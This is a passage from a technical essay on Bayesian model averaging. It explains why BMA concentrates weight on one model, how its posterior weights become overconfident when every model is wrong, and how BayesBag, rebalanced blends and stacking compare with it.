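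A numerical error is one possible cause. If a tree is wrong on 35% of about 1,300 training cases, its likelihood is around 10⁻³⁷⁶, which ordinary floating-point arithmetic rounds to zero. A program that doesn't work with logarithms could then give every tree a weight of zero. This is a guess, but such an error would affect large datasets with high error rates, such as yeast and cmc. Without those two, BMA and the single tree both average 83.5%, about what one would expect if BMA selects one model.

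Without those datasets, combination's lead over BMA shrinks from 2.3 points to about 1.5. Some of the remaining lead is hard to explain. On the autos dataset, bagging scored 69.76%, a single tree 81.46% and combination 84.39%. Combination was supposed to use the same ten trees as bagging, and no weighting gives any tree more than a quarter of the vote. A gain of nearly 15 points is large for such mild reweighting. Soybean and zoo show the same pattern on a smaller scale. The trees may have differed in some other way, such as how heavily the program pruned them, in which case part of combination's lead doesn't come from the weights.

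A smaller experiment in the same paper tests Minka's explanation more directly. Monteith and colleagues took a simple neural network built from overlapping layers of tiles and treated each layer as a separate model. They designed one task so that a single layer could reproduce the true function exactly, and BMA did better than bagging on it, with an error of 0.006 against 0.071. BMA did worse, with an error of 0.270 against 0.109, on a wavy function that needed a blend of layers because a single layer would fit it badly. On the three real datasets in this experiment, the two methods differed by at most 0.001.

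Davidson and Fan (2006), in *When Efficient Model Averaging Out-Performs Boosting and Bagging*, accept Minka's distinction but use it to defend averaging. They argue that averaging should beat combination when the data leave it very uncertain which model is best, for example because many of the class labels are wrong. When they randomly changed 20% of the training labels in a credit dataset, their average of random decision trees had an error rate of 30.6%, compared with 34.3% for bagging and 42.4% for boosting.

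But their random trees use questions chosen without looking at the data, and the method averages the trees' predictions equally. Their other method averages trees trained on simulated datasets. Neither method gives a tree more weight for fitting the real data better than the others, so neither can concentrate the weight on a single tree. The results are good evidence for averaging many trees, but they provide little evidence about using posterior probabilities as weights.

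### How much the noise model contributes

A decision tree that just names a class doesn't give the data a probability, so BMA needs an extra assumption before it can weigh one tree against another. The usual one is that the true tree is wrong on each case with the same probability ε, independently of the others. A tree that classifies r of n cases correctly then has the likelihood

$$(1-\varepsilon)^{r}\,\varepsilon^{\,n-r}$$

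Monteith and colleagues illustrate this with two trees that classify 95 and 94 of 100 cases correctly. If each tree's error rate is used as its ε, the likelihoods are 0.95⁹⁵ × 0.05⁵ = 2.39 × 10⁻⁹ and 0.94⁹⁴ × 0.06⁶ = 1.39 × 10⁻¹⁰. The first tree gets 17 times the weight of the second for being right on one more case. With the same accuracies on 1,000 cases, the ratio would be about 2 trillion.

The ratio would be reasonable if the assumption were true. A true tree that errs only 5% of the time rarely makes a mistake, so a mistake is strong evidence against a tree. If both trees have the same ε, each extra mistake divides a tree's weight by (1 − ε)/ε, which depends heavily on the assumed error rate:

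| Assumed error rate ε | Odds from one fewer mistake | Odds from three fewer mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 to 1 | 6,859 to 1 |
| 10% | 9 to 1 | 729 to 1 |
| 20% | 4 to 1 | 64 to 1 |
| 30% | 2.3 to 1 | 13 to 1 |
| 40% | 1.5 to 1 | 3.4 to 1 |

Analysts usually estimate ε from the training data, where trees look more accurate than they are. If a tree is wrong on 5% of its training cases but 20% of new ones, the calculation uses the first row when the third would be more accurate. The assumption that mistakes are independent also distorts the result. A tree that misjudges a group of similar patients gets all of them wrong, and the formula counts each patient as separate evidence against it, as with the clerk who entered each coin toss ten times.

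So the noise model explains much of why the weights are so extreme on small datasets. With a more cautious noise model, the same problem would appear on larger datasets. Even with an assumed error rate of 40%, a model that makes 17 fewer mistakes than another is favored by about 1,000 to 1, and on 10,000 cases 17 mistakes is a difference in accuracy of 0.17 percentage points. The weights can also be extreme when the data are noisy, which may be why Domingos's trading rules behaved as they did. If one rule is right on 55% of 1,000 days and another on 53%, the formula with each rule's own error rate gives odds of about 25 to 1.

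In his bagging paper, Domingos also tried estimating a separate error rate for each part of a tree from the class frequencies there, much as in his thesis. Equal votes still did better, so the single error rate can't be the whole explanation.

### Overfitting or the wrong question?

Domingos said that BMA overfits, and Minka said that people were using it for a problem it doesn't solve. Both can be true of the same experiment, but they are different faults. Overfitting means that BMA puts its weight on a model that looks best on the training data but isn't. Minka's objection applies even if BMA puts its weight on the best model, because it ignores the other models, which could have corrected that model's mistakes.

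In the circles example, the three circles are fixed in advance and the topmost one really is the most accurate, so nothing overfits in the long run. BMA still loses to the equal vote, so the fault Minka described can occur without the one Domingos described. The reverse is also possible. If one of 25 trees were exactly right but another had memorized its training data and looked better, BMA could pick the wrong tree even though selecting a single tree was the right aim.

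The way Domingos calculated likelihoods in his thesis probably made overfitting worse. Suppose 18 of 20 training examples are positive, and one rule set covers all 20 with a single rule while another has a separate rule for each example. With observed frequencies as probabilities, the single rule has a likelihood of 0.9¹⁸ × 0.1² = 0.0015, while the 20 separate rules have a likelihood of 1 because each fits its only example perfectly. The separate rules therefore get 666 times the weight. A marginal likelihood, which averages over a flat prior for each rule's class probability, instead favors the single rule by about 263 to 1. This averaging is BMA's usual protection against overfitting, and the calculation with observed frequencies omits it.

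In *Why Averaging Classifiers Can Protect Against Overfitting*, Freund et al. weight every hypothesis exponentially by its training error, as BMA does under a fixed ε, and show that the predictions are much more stable than those of the best hypothesis alone. This doesn't contradict Domingos, because he compared averaging with giving many models equal votes, not with choosing one model. An exponentially weighted average can overfit less than a single model and still more than an equal vote.

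Domingos's correlations are some evidence against overfitting as the main cause. If trees with fewer errors on their training samples also tended to have fewer errors on other cases, BMA was usually favoring better trees. But the correlation was above 0.5 in only half the datasets where it was positive, and a relationship that weak doesn't justify odds of thousands to one.

The two faults should respond differently to more data. Chance patterns cause less overfitting as a dataset grows, so BMA should at least get better at choosing the right single model. The fault Minka identified, concentration of the weight on one model, gets worse because BMA loses any useful blend it had while the models were hard to tell apart. Calculating the weights on cases that the trees had not trained on would also distinguish the two faults, because it would remove most of the overfitting but not the concentration.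 Minka varied the amount of data only for the circles. Monteith and colleagues used each of their 50 datasets at one size and calculated the weights from the training cases. Their results fit Minka's explanation but can't show how much of BMA's deficit on the benchmarks comes from each fault.

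## How overconfident do the weights become?

Here, BMA counts as overconfident when it gives one model nearly all the weight, but another dataset of the same size could easily have given that weight to a different model. By this standard, Domingos's very unequal weights would have been reasonable if another dataset of the same size had produced nearly the same ones.

Weights can therefore be concentrated without being overconfident. If 99.9% of the weight falls on the same false model in every sample of 10,000 observations, the result is at least repeatable. An analyst can check for overconfidence without knowing the true process by collecting a second sample or approximating one from the existing data.

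### Two equally wrong models

Suppose the coin is fair again, but the candidates now give heads a probability of 0.4 and 0.6. The two models are equally wrong and start with even odds. Each head multiplies the odds on the 0.6 model by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. The log odds therefore move up or down by ln 1.5 = 0.405 on every toss, with equal probability:

$$\ln \frac{p(0.6 \mid \text{data})}{p(0.4 \mid \text{data})} = 0.405 \times (\text{heads} - \text{tails})$$

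The log odds follow a random walk. Their expected value stays at zero, but their standard deviation is 0.405 times the square root of the number of tosses, so they tend to drift further from zero as the tosses continue. Neither model has an expected lead that could outweigh the chance variation, as one did with the 0.4 and 0.7 models.

One model gets more than 99% of the weight when the heads and tails counts differ by at least 12, which puts the log odds beyond 4.6 in either direction. That happens in about 27% of runs of 100 tosses, about 91% of runs of 10,000, and 99.1% of runs of a million. Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, point out that only 11 possible counts of heads leave both weights between 1% and 99%, and that these counts become a smaller share of the likely results as the run gets longer.

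If two people each toss this coin 10,000 times, there is a 42% chance that both will end up with more than 99% of the weight on one model, but not the same one. In about half of all runs of that length, the odds favor one model by more than 500 billion to 1. BMA's forecast starts at the correct value, 0.5, and ends near 0.4 or 0.6.

### Which ties are harmful

Yang and Zhu derived what happens in general when two models are equally far from the truth and have the same number of free parameters. The result depends on how the models' predictions compare at their best parameter values. With a fair coin, the possibilities are:

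| Relation between the two models | Example (chance of heads) | Weight on the first model in very large samples |
|---|---|---|
| They overlap around the best value | Between 0.4 and 0.6, against anything from 0 to 1 | Settles at 5/6 |
| They meet only at the best value | Above 0.5, against below 0.5 | Equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1 |
| Their best versions predict differently | 0.6, against 0.4 | Near 0 in half of samples and near 1 in the other half |

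They call these behaviors good, bad and ugly. Free parameters don't prevent the ugly one. If one model allows only values above 0.6 and the other only values below 0.4, each model's best version is at the edge of its range, and the weights again go to 0 or 1 by chance.

In *Bayesian Convergence and the Fair-Balance Paradox*, the philosopher Bengt Autzen (2017) imagines someone who is sure that a fair coin is biased but has no idea in which direction. This person's two models, a bias toward heads and a bias toward tails, meet only at 0.5. However many tosses the person sees, there is a 10% chance that the heads model ends up with a weight above 0.9, and another 10% chance that the tails model does. Autzen thinks the chance of such strong support for either false model should shrink to zero as data accumulate, a requirement he calls the Bayesian Modesty Principle and which BMA violates.

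Yang and Zhu worry less about this case, because the estimated chance of heads would be close to 0.5 under both models, and anyone who looked at the estimates would notice that they agree. With 0.4 and 0.6, the models never come to agree, so looking at the estimates doesn't help.

BMA's calculation is correct given the models it was offered. If the chance of heads had to be 0.4 or 0.6, 12 extra heads would be strong evidence for 0.6. One could therefore blame whoever left the fair coin off the list, a position Yang and Zhu describe as blaming "user error". They object that a method shouldn't be so sensitive to the assumed models, since even the elaborate models that specialists have developed over decades are false.

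### Overconfident before reliable

Exact ties are rare, so Yang and Zhu also tried a coin with slightly unequal models, 0.42 and 0.6. The 0.42 model is closer to the truth and eventually gets all the weight. Autzen describes cases like this as more benign for that reason, but the worse model can get very strong support along the way:

| Tosses | 0.4 against 0.6: either model above 99% | 0.42 against 0.6: better model above 99% | 0.42 against 0.6: worse model above 99% |
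|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 27% | 14% | 7% |
| 1,000 | 73% | 59% | 15% |
| 10,000 | 91% | 97% | 1.5% |

Yang and Zhu write that the method "becomes overconfident before it becomes reliable". The chance that the worse model gets a weight above 99% doubles between 100 and 1,000 tosses. After 1,000 tosses, about one in five weights above 99% is on the worse model. Yang and Zhu found that the worse model gets such a weight in more than 1% of runs at every length from 36 to 11,611 tosses.

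If one of the models were true, this would rarely happen. Suppose the coin really lands heads 42% of the time. Each toss then multiplies the odds on the 0.6 model by 0.6/0.42 with probability 0.42, and by 0.4/0.58 with probability 0.58. The average multiplier is 0.6 + 0.4 = 1, so odds that start at 1 still average 1 after any number of tosses. Because the odds are always positive, they can be 99 or more in at most 1/99 of runs. The false model therefore gets at least 99% of the weight in no more than about 1% of runs. With a fair coin, the average multiplier is 1.06, and this limit no longer holds.

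How far apart the models are also matters. The 0.4 and 0.6 models are equally wrong, so the 0.42 model has the same expected lead over either of them, 0.0074 nats per toss. But each toss moves the log odds by about 0.36 nats against the 0.6 model and only about 0.04 against the 0.4 model, because 0.4 and 0.42 give such similar probabilities. Against the 0.4 model, the lead therefore outgrows the chance variation before the weights become extreme, and the worse model practically never gets strong support.

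### Certainty about evolutionary trees

Yang and Zhu were trying to explain a problem with inferring phylogenetic trees, which show the order in which species branched off from common ancestors. Biologists often infer these trees by comparing candidates, each of which combines a possible tree with a model of how DNA changes along its branches. The model of DNA change is always a simplification, so every candidate is false as a whole, even the one with the correct tree.

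The resulting probabilities are very high. The first such calculation, for five species of great apes, used only 739 DNA positions and gave its best tree a probability of 0.9999. Biologists now commonly report a branch's probability only if it is below 100%, because most are 100%. Some of these probabilities must be misleading because, as Yang and Zhu note, DNA and the proteins it encodes can give different trees for the same species, each with extremely high probability.

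Biologists can also measure support for a group of species by resampling the positions in the sequences many times, finding the best-fitting tree each time, and counting how often the group appears. In *Bayesian and maximum likelihood phylogenetic analyses of protein sequence data*, Mar, Harlow and Ragan (2005) found that on real protein data the Bayesian probability of a group reached 100% when the group appeared in only about 80% of the resampled trees. A group with a reported probability of 100% can therefore fail to appear when the data change slightly. This doesn't prove that the Bayesian probability is too high, because statisticians disagree about how to interpret the resampling figure for trees.

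To test their explanation, Yang and Zhu simulated DNA for four species that had all split at the same moment. They allowed some positions to change faster than others but analyzed the data with a model that ignored this. The three candidate trees, which each group the species into two pairs, were equally wrong. One of them still got a probability above 99% in 8% of the datasets with the shortest sequences and 97% of those with the longest.

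They then made one tree correct but gave it a very short inner branch, so the data contained little evidence for it. With sequences of 1,000 positions, a wrong tree had a probability above 99% in 3.8% of datasets. With 10,000 positions, the share rose to 16.6%. The correct tree gets nearly all the probability once there is enough data, but until then, a biologist who collected ten times as much data could be more likely to report a wrong tree with near-certainty.

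The simulations show that false models of DNA change can produce this kind of certainty, but not how much of the certainty in published trees comes from them. Another explanation is that neighboring positions influence each other, so the analysis counts the same evidence several times. Yang and Zhu reply that the DNA between genes gives more extreme probabilities than genes do, even though its positions probably change more independently. The reply isn't conclusive, because they also say that this DNA usually contains more information, which would raise the probabilities anyway.

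Adding the simultaneous split as a candidate would solve the problem in the simulations, just as adding a fair coin would solve it when the candidate coins have probabilities of heads of 0.4 and 0.6. But biologists may have good reason to think that no simultaneous split occurred, and Yang and Zhu say that the results would depend heavily on the prior probability given to the added candidate.

### When more data favor worse models

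In the coin and tree examples, chance temporarily puts the weight on the wrong model. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) reports a regression example in which the weights move systematically toward worse models as the sample grows.

A fair coin flip determines how the computer generates each observation (x, y). On heads, x is a random number between −1 and 1, and y is normally distributed noise with mean zero. On tails, the point is exactly (0, 0). The candidate models are polynomials of increasing degree that all assume the same amount of noise at every x. The simplest model contains the correct curve, which is the flat line y = 0, and the distribution with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. The points at (0, 0) look harmless because they lie exactly on the correct line.

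As the sample grew, the posterior probability moved to increasingly complicated curves whose predictions had large squared errors. When Grünwald and van Ommen left out the exact points, ordinary Bayesian averaging worked well. These results don't contradict the concentration theorem, because these regression models don't satisfy its conditions.

Their explanation is that a mixture of distributions can get a better log score than any single distribution in the set. In this example, a mixture of complicated curves can probably approximate the uneven noise, because the curves all pass close to (0, 0) but spread out elsewhere. A single curve with constant noise can't do that. The posterior's log score therefore improves while its estimate of the curve gets worse.

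One method repairs the problem by adjusting the learning rate, the power to which the likelihood is raised. For each possible rate, it forecasts every observation from the earlier ones. It scores the parameter values in the posterior separately and averages their scores, instead of scoring the averaged forecast. This removes the advantage a mixture gets from averaging forecasts. In one example with 100 points, the method chose a rate of about 0.4 and predicted well. Ordinary Bayesian methods for choosing the rate gave values near 1, the standard value, which didn't help.

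Another sample would probably also move the weights toward complicated curves, so comparing samples might not reveal the problem. Grünwald and van Ommen designed the data to show what can go wrong, and they say further study is needed to find out whether the same problem occurs with real data.

### Two published comparisons

In *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (2020), Oelrich, Ding and colleagues looked for unstable weights in published research. Their first case is a well-known model of the economy by Frank Smets and Rafael Wouters, which describes seven economic series. Smets and Wouters compared the base model with eight variants that fixed some of its parameters. One variant had a posterior probability of 0.99, the base model had 0.01, and the other seven variants had probabilities near zero.

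Oelrich and colleagues had no second economic history to check this against, so they imitated one by resampling the original data. They drew blocks of consecutive observations, which preserve most of the dependence between one period and the next, and joined them into a new series. They did this 1,000 times and calculated the nine probabilities for each series.

If the original 0.99 had been reliable, nearly all the resamples should have given a similar result for the same variant. Only 35% gave any model a probability above 0.99, and five different models reached that level. In many resamples, a variant that originally had a probability of 0.00 got more than 0.9. Resampling is an approximation, partly because it joins periods that weren't next to each other, but the approximation would have to be very poor for the original result to be reliable. Smets and Wouters kept using the base model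 despite its probability of 0.01.

The second case is a brain-imaging study of how three regions interact when people hear speech. To find out which region receives the sound signal first, the researchers added up the probabilities of all the models in which the signal enters at the same region. The total for one region was 1.00. Oelrich and colleagues obtained the same figure from the 25 people in the data, after removing one person whose data appeared twice.

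They then resampled the people 10,000 times. Most resamples strongly favored the original region, but a substantial minority strongly favored another one. Very few were inconclusive. A researcher with a different group of 25 people would therefore probably also have reported a definite answer, but might have named another region.

### What makes the weights unstable

Oelrich and colleagues also calculated how much the log Bayes factor varies from sample to sample when an analyst compares two linear regressions. Both models assume normally distributed noise with a known variance σ², while the true noise variance is σ\*². The variance of the log Bayes factor is then

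$$\operatorname{Var}(\ln B_{12}) = \frac{\sigma_*^2}{\sigma^2}\cdot\frac{\lVert\hat\mu_1-\hat\mu_2\rVert^2}{\sigma^2} + \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\sigma_*^2}{\sigma^2}\right)^2\lVert H_1-H_2\rVert_F^2$$

The formula contains three causes of instability:

- **The models approximate the truth differently.** The vector μ̂₁ contains model 1's best approximation to the true average of each observation, and μ̂₂ contains model 2's. The first term adds up the squared differences between them.
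- **The models have flexibility that they don't share.** The matrix H₁ turns the data into model 1's fitted values, and H₂ does the same for model 2. The squared size of their difference is roughly the number of ways of adjusting to the data that only one of the models has.
- **The models understate the noise.** The ratio σ\*²/σ² is above 1 if the true noise is larger than the models assume, and it increases both terms.

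Suppose two models without free parameters make predictions that differ by half a noise standard deviation for each of 100 observations. If both models describe the noise correctly, the variance of the log Bayes factor is 100 × 0.25 = 25, so its standard deviation is 5 nats. If one model is true, the expected log Bayes factor in its favor is 12.5 nats, and the other model gets more than 99% of the weight in only about 0.03% of samples. But if the models are equally wrong, the expected log Bayes factor is zero, and one of them gets more than 99% of the weight by chance in 36% of samples.

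If the models instead assume half the true noise standard deviation, the standard deviation of the log Bayes factor rises from 5 to 20 nats. Any expected lead also becomes four times as large, so the same model still comes out ahead. But the weights are more extreme, and if the models are equally wrong, one of them gets more than 99% of the weight in 82% of samples.

The formula doesn't include how wrong the models are, so two bad models that predict nearly the same thing give a stable comparison. But badly wrong models have more room to disagree, because they can be far from each other as well as from the truth. Oelrich and colleagues conclude that the advice to represent uncertainty with a few very different models can work if there are many other models in between. With only a handful of models, they expect the probabilities to be overconfident.

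Their proof covers linear regression, and they have only numerical experiments for models with different unknown noise variances. The proof also doesn't fully explain their economic case, where the variants seem very similar. They extend the formula to models of several series at once, like the economic one, and show that some differences in prediction then affect the weights much more than others. A small difference can have a large effect if it involves a combination of series whose variability the models understate. That could explain the economic result, but they don't show that it does.

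### A weight of 1.000 from 20 observations

Few people write hundreds of candidate models by hand, but a language model can generate them quickly. In Large Language Bayes, the user describes a problem in words, a language model writes many statistical programs for it, and BMA averages their results. Bhide, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested the BMA weights on expected yearly losses from natural hazards in US counties in *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings*.

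For each of three hazards, they had a language model write 250 programs and discarded duplicates and programs that didn't run. They fitted the rest to 20 counties and tested the forecasts on ten others. They compared BMA with a form of stacking that chooses weights by predictive performance but includes a penalty for moving away from BMA's weights. Higher scores are better:

| Hazard | Largest BMA weight | Largest stacking weights | BMA log score | Stacking log score |
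|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane | 1.000 | 0.759, 0.238, 0.003 | −5.983 | −5.999 |
| Inland flood | 1.000 | 0.588, 0.412 | −370.340 | −370.340 |
| Wildfire | 0.998 | 0.666, 0.334 | −177.922 | −177.897 |

BMA gave one program practically all the weight every time, yet its forecasts scored about as well as stacking's, so concentrating the weight need not harm prediction on a given test. But the weight of 1.000 in the hurricane result is misleading, because stacking put its weight on three other programs, to which BMA had given almost none, and their blend predicted nearly as well. Someone who read the BMA weights as a summary of the evidence would wrongly conclude that the 20 counties were enough to rule those programs out.

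The nearly equal scores are weaker evidence than they look, though. On the flood task, −370 nats over ten counties is an average of −37 per county, which a normally distributed forecast would typically get if the true loss were about eight standard deviations from its center. Both methods probably failed on the same few counties with unusually large losses, which would hide smaller differences elsewhere. The flood scores are also identical to three decimals even though stacking moved 41% of the weight to a second program, so the two programs probably made almost the same predictions.

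Bhide and colleagues didn't repeat the calculation with another 20 counties, so they haven't shown directly that BMA would have chosen different programs. They also warn that stacking's more even weights may not represent the true uncertainty, because they still depend on which programs the language model happened to write.

### Averaging over resampled data

Resampling can also be used to reduce overconfidence. Huggins and Miller (2020), in *Reproducible Model Selection Using Bagged Posteriors*, study a method called BayesBag, which biologists first suggested for evolutionary trees in the early 2000s. It applies bagging to the model probabilities. The analyst resamples the data B times, calculates the posterior model probabilities for each resample, and averages them:

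$$p^*(k \mid \text{data}) \approx \frac{1}{B} \sum_{b=1}^{B} p(k \mid \text{data}_b)$$

With 56 heads in 100 tosses, BMA gives the 0.6 model a weight of 99.2% against the 0.4 model. Many resamples of those tosses contain fewer heads, and some favor the 0.4 model, so the weight averaged over resamples is only about 87%. The difference is larger in longer runs. With 5,050 heads in 10,000 tosses, BMA's odds on the 0.6 model are about 4 × 10¹⁷ to 1, while the averaged weight is 84%.

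Huggins and Miller prove that this holds generally for two equally good models. In large samples, BMA gives all the weight to one model, and each model has a one-half probability of receiving it. If the resamples are as large as the original data, the weight averaged over resamples is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so it exceeds 99% for one model or the other in only 2% of samples. If the resamples are a shrinking fraction of the data, but not too small, the averaged weight approaches one half.

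The method also helps if one model is somewhat better. Suppose its expected lead is twice the standard deviation of the log odds. In large samples, BMA then gives nearly all the weight to the worse model about 2% of the time. By Huggins and Miller's formula, the averaged weight on the better model falls below 10% in about 0.05% of samples. (They print a figure below 0.007%, which doesn't match the formula.)

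The main drawback is computing time, because the analyst has to calculate about 100 posteriors instead of one, although these can run in parallel. The method is also more cautious than necessary when one of the models is true, and smaller resamples make it more cautious still. For 10,000 observations, Huggins and Miller's default is resamples of about 6,300, or 1,000 if the models are probably badly wrong. In the example with 5,050 heads, resamples of 1,000 reduce the averaged weight from 84% to 62%. For data that depend on each other, such as economic time series, Huggins and Miller suggest resampling in blocks but leave the theory to future work.

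A strict Bayesian could object that the data are known, so there is no reason to average over datasets that nobody observed. *Reproducible Parameter Inference Using Bagged Posteriors* (2023) justifies the averaging with Jeffrey conditionalization, a rule for updating beliefs when the evidence is itself uncertain. Accepting this justification means treating the observed dataset as one of many that could have occurred. The averaged weight then reflects how consistently data like these would favor a model, whereas BMA's weight is the probability that the model generated the observed data.

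BayesBag doesn't turn BMA into a way to combine models. With the 0.4 and 0.7 models and 1,000 tosses of a fair coin, nearly all resamples favor the 0.4 model. That model's averaged weight is typically above 99.9%, so the forecast probability of heads is still close to 0.4.

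## What does averaging guarantee, and what does combining add?

BMA's total log loss exceeds any candidate's by at most a fixed amount that depends only on that candidate's prior probability. (Log loss is the log score with its sign reversed, so lower is better.) This holds for any data, even if every candidate is false. Methods that combine models can do far better than BMA when the truth lies between the candidates, but they need data to learn the weights.

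### A bound for any data

BMA gives the whole record a probability that is a weighted sum over the candidates. No term in the sum is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any one term. Taking logarithms and reversing the sign gives the bound:

$$p_{\text{BMA}}(\text{data}) = \sum_j p(j)\,p_j(\text{data}) \;\ge\; p(k)\,p_k(\text{data})$$

$$-\ln p_{\text{BMA}}(\text{data}) \;\le\; -\ln p_k(\text{data}) + \ln\frac{1}{p(k)}$$

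The left side of the second line also equals the sum of BMA's losses on its successive forecasts. Each forecast is the probability of the next observation given the earlier ones, and multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole record. In the three-day weather example, BMA gives the first wet day a probability of 0.5, the dry day 0.32 and the second wet day 0.5. Their product is 0.080, the same as the weighted sum.

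With two equally weighted models, BMA's total log score over the whole record can fall below the better model's by at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats. With a thousand, the limit is 6.9 nats. Because the limit doesn't grow with the record, the loss per observation shrinks toward zero as the record gets longer. BMA also can't beat the best candidate over the whole record, because a weighted average of probabilities is never higher than the largest of them.

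If one candidate is true, no forecaster can expect a lower log loss than that candidate's, so BMA comes within a fixed distance of the best possible result. BMA is exactly optimal on average if the data-generating process draws its model and parameters from the forecaster's prior. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017) point out in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* that this optimality holds on average over the prior, so it need not hold for a particular set of parameter values.

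### Averaging compared with choosing

A forecaster who always uses the model that is currently ahead has no such protection. Suppose wet and dry days alternate, starting with a wet one, and the candidates are the models that give rain an 80% and a 20% chance. The forecaster averages the models when they are tied, so the loss on the first wet day is 0.69 nats. The 80% model is then ahead, so the forecaster uses it for the dry day and loses 1.61 nats, after which the models are tied again. The forecaster loses 2.30 nats every two days, compared with 1.83 for BMA and for either model used throughout. After 100 days, the forecaster has lost 23.5 nats more than BMA or either model.

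Averaging can therefore be useful even when the models are wrong. Steel quotes the statistician Edward George, who wrote in 1999 that BMA is well suited to improving on single selected models when all the candidates are misspecified. George reasoned that averaging expands the set of models to include "adaptive convex combinations", blends whose weights change with the data.

BMA never beats the best candidate over a whole record if its weights keep updating. If the forecaster stops updating them after some training data, the average becomes a fixed blend, which can beat every candidate on new data. With the coin models that give heads a probability of 0.4 and 0.7, BMA's forecast after five heads in ten tosses is 0.502. If frozen at that value, the forecast would beat both models on new tosses of a fair coin. Hoeting and colleagues also froze the weights after the training half in their liver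 example, so BMA could gain from blending there. But if the training record is long, the weights have already moved onto one model and blending can add little.

### Buying and holding

BMA can satisfy the bound and still forecast poorly. For example, when a fair coin lands heads 500 times in 1,000 tosses, the 0.4 model's total log loss is 713.6 nats and BMA's is 714.3, which is 0.69 higher and within the bound. A fixed blend with weights of 2/3 and 1/3 forecasts 0.5 every time, and its loss is only 693.1 nats. BMA's loss is 21 nats higher than the blend's, so the blend assigned the sequence of tosses a probability about 1.5 billion times as high as BMA did.

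A useful comparison is with two investment funds that bet all their money on every coin toss at fair odds, so a winning stake doubles and a losing one is lost. One fund always puts 40% of its money on heads and 60% on tails, while the other puts 70% on heads and 30% on tails. A head multiplies the first fund's money by 0.8 and the second's by 1.4, and a tail multiplies them by 1.2 and 0.6. After one head and one tail, the first fund has 96% of its original money and the second has 84%.

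An investor who splits a million dollars equally between the funds and never trades will have less than a tenth of a cent after 500 heads and 500 tails. An investor who rebalances before every toss to keep two thirds of the money in the first fund will still have the million, because the gains in one fund exactly cancel the losses in the other on every toss.

BMA is like the investor who never trades. The prior probabilities are the initial shares, and the posterior probabilities are the shares after each fund's results have changed them. A fixed blend is like the investor who keeps restoring the same shares. The survey *Online Portfolio Selection* (2012) calls these strategies buy and hold and the constant rebalanced portfolio. In *Bayesian Ensembling* (2025), Waxman, Llorente and Djurić show that learning a blend's weights as data arrive is mathematically the same problem as learning how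 to rebalance. They also note that BMA is a special case of Hedge, a standard algorithm for following the best of several experts. Hedge and BMA are designed to keep up with the best expert, so they don't search for a better mixture.

### A prior over the weights

The investor who rebalances needs to know the right shares. To find the corresponding weights for models, Minka treats them as unknown and applies BMA to the blends. In the coin example, a blend with weight w on the 0.4 model forecasts heads with probability 0.7 − 0.3w. Each value of w is a new candidate, and the forecaster can start with a flat prior on w from 0 to 1. The posterior still concentrates, but now on the best blend, at w = 2/3.

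Estimating the weight w precisely takes a lot of data. The share of heads in n tosses has a standard error of 0.5/√n. The two models' forecasts differ by only 0.3, so the standard error of the estimated weight is (0.5/0.3)/√n, or about 1.67/√n. With ten tosses that is 0.53, more than half the range of possible weights. Five heads in ten tosses reduce the posterior standard deviation of w only from 0.29, its value under the flat prior, to 0.27. With 100 tosses the standard error is 0.17, so weights from about a third to 1 remain plausible. Reducing it to 0.05 takes about 1,100 tosses.

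The forecaster doesn't have to know the weight precisely to forecast well, though. The table gives the total log loss beyond that of a forecaster who knows the true chance of heads, for records with exactly the expected number of heads:

| Tosses | Fair coin: BMA on the two models | Fair coin: BMA on the blends | 0.4 coin: BMA on the two models | 0.4 coin: BMA on the blends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
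| 10 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 2.7 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 21.1 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 2.7 |
| 10,000 | 204.8 | 3.2 | 0.7 | 3.9 |

On the fair coin, ordinary BMA's loss grows in proportion to the number of tosses, while the extra loss from learning the weight grows only with the logarithm of that number. If the 0.4 model is true, ordinary BMA has the lower loss from 100 tosses on, but only by 2 nats over 1,000 tosses. On the fair coin, where a blend is needed, ignoring the blends adds 19 nats over the same number of tosses.

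The information theorist Thomas Cover proposed the investing version of this remedy in 1991. *Online Universal Dirichlet Factor Portfolios* (2023) describes his strategy as an average of all possible portfolios, each weighted by its return so far. According to *Can We Learn to Beat the Best Stock* (2011), the best rebalanced portfolio chosen in hindsight can end up with more money than Cover's, but the ratio between them grows no faster than n to the power (m − 1)/2, where n is the number of trading periods and m is the number of stocks. The logarithm of this bound is half of ln n for each weight that is free to vary, and BMA's loss grows at the same rate for each unknown parameter. Combining 15 models requires 14 free weights, so ten times as much data can add about 16 nats to the loss.

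The same paper describes Cover's guarantee as having little practical use, because real rebalanced portfolios often don't grow exponentially with the number of trading days. Similarly, in forecasting, if the best blend is only slightly better than the best model, the loss from learning the weights can exceed the gain from blending for a long time.

Averaging over every possible blend is also slow with many models, so practical methods usually keep a single set of weights and adjust it after each observation. Waxman and colleagues describe one called Soft-Bayes, which moves the weights only part of the way to the values BMA would give them. In the coin example, steps shorter than two thirds of the full distance keep the weights from collapsing onto the 0.4 model, and small steps keep them near the best blend. In all of Waxman and colleagues' experiments, which included neural networks and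 models of financial volatility, methods that learned a blend clearly outperformed BMA.

### How stacking sets the weights

Stacking looks for the one set of weights that would have predicted the existing data best. Yao and colleagues define it for the log score as

$$\max_{w}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln\sum_k w_k\,p_k(x_i \mid x_{-i})$$

where the weights are nonnegative and add up to one, and x₋ᵢ means all the observations except the i-th. The sum over models is inside the logarithm, so a model can earn weight by predicting well where the others predict badly. Leaving out the observation being scored prevents a flexible model from earning weight just for memorizing the data.

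Earlier versions of stacking combined single predicted values to minimize squared error. Yao and colleagues extended the method to whole probability distributions. An exact calculation would require fitting every model n times, once without each observation, so they fit each model once and reweight the result to approximate those n fits. Where a diagnostic indicates that the approximation is unreliable, they refit the model.

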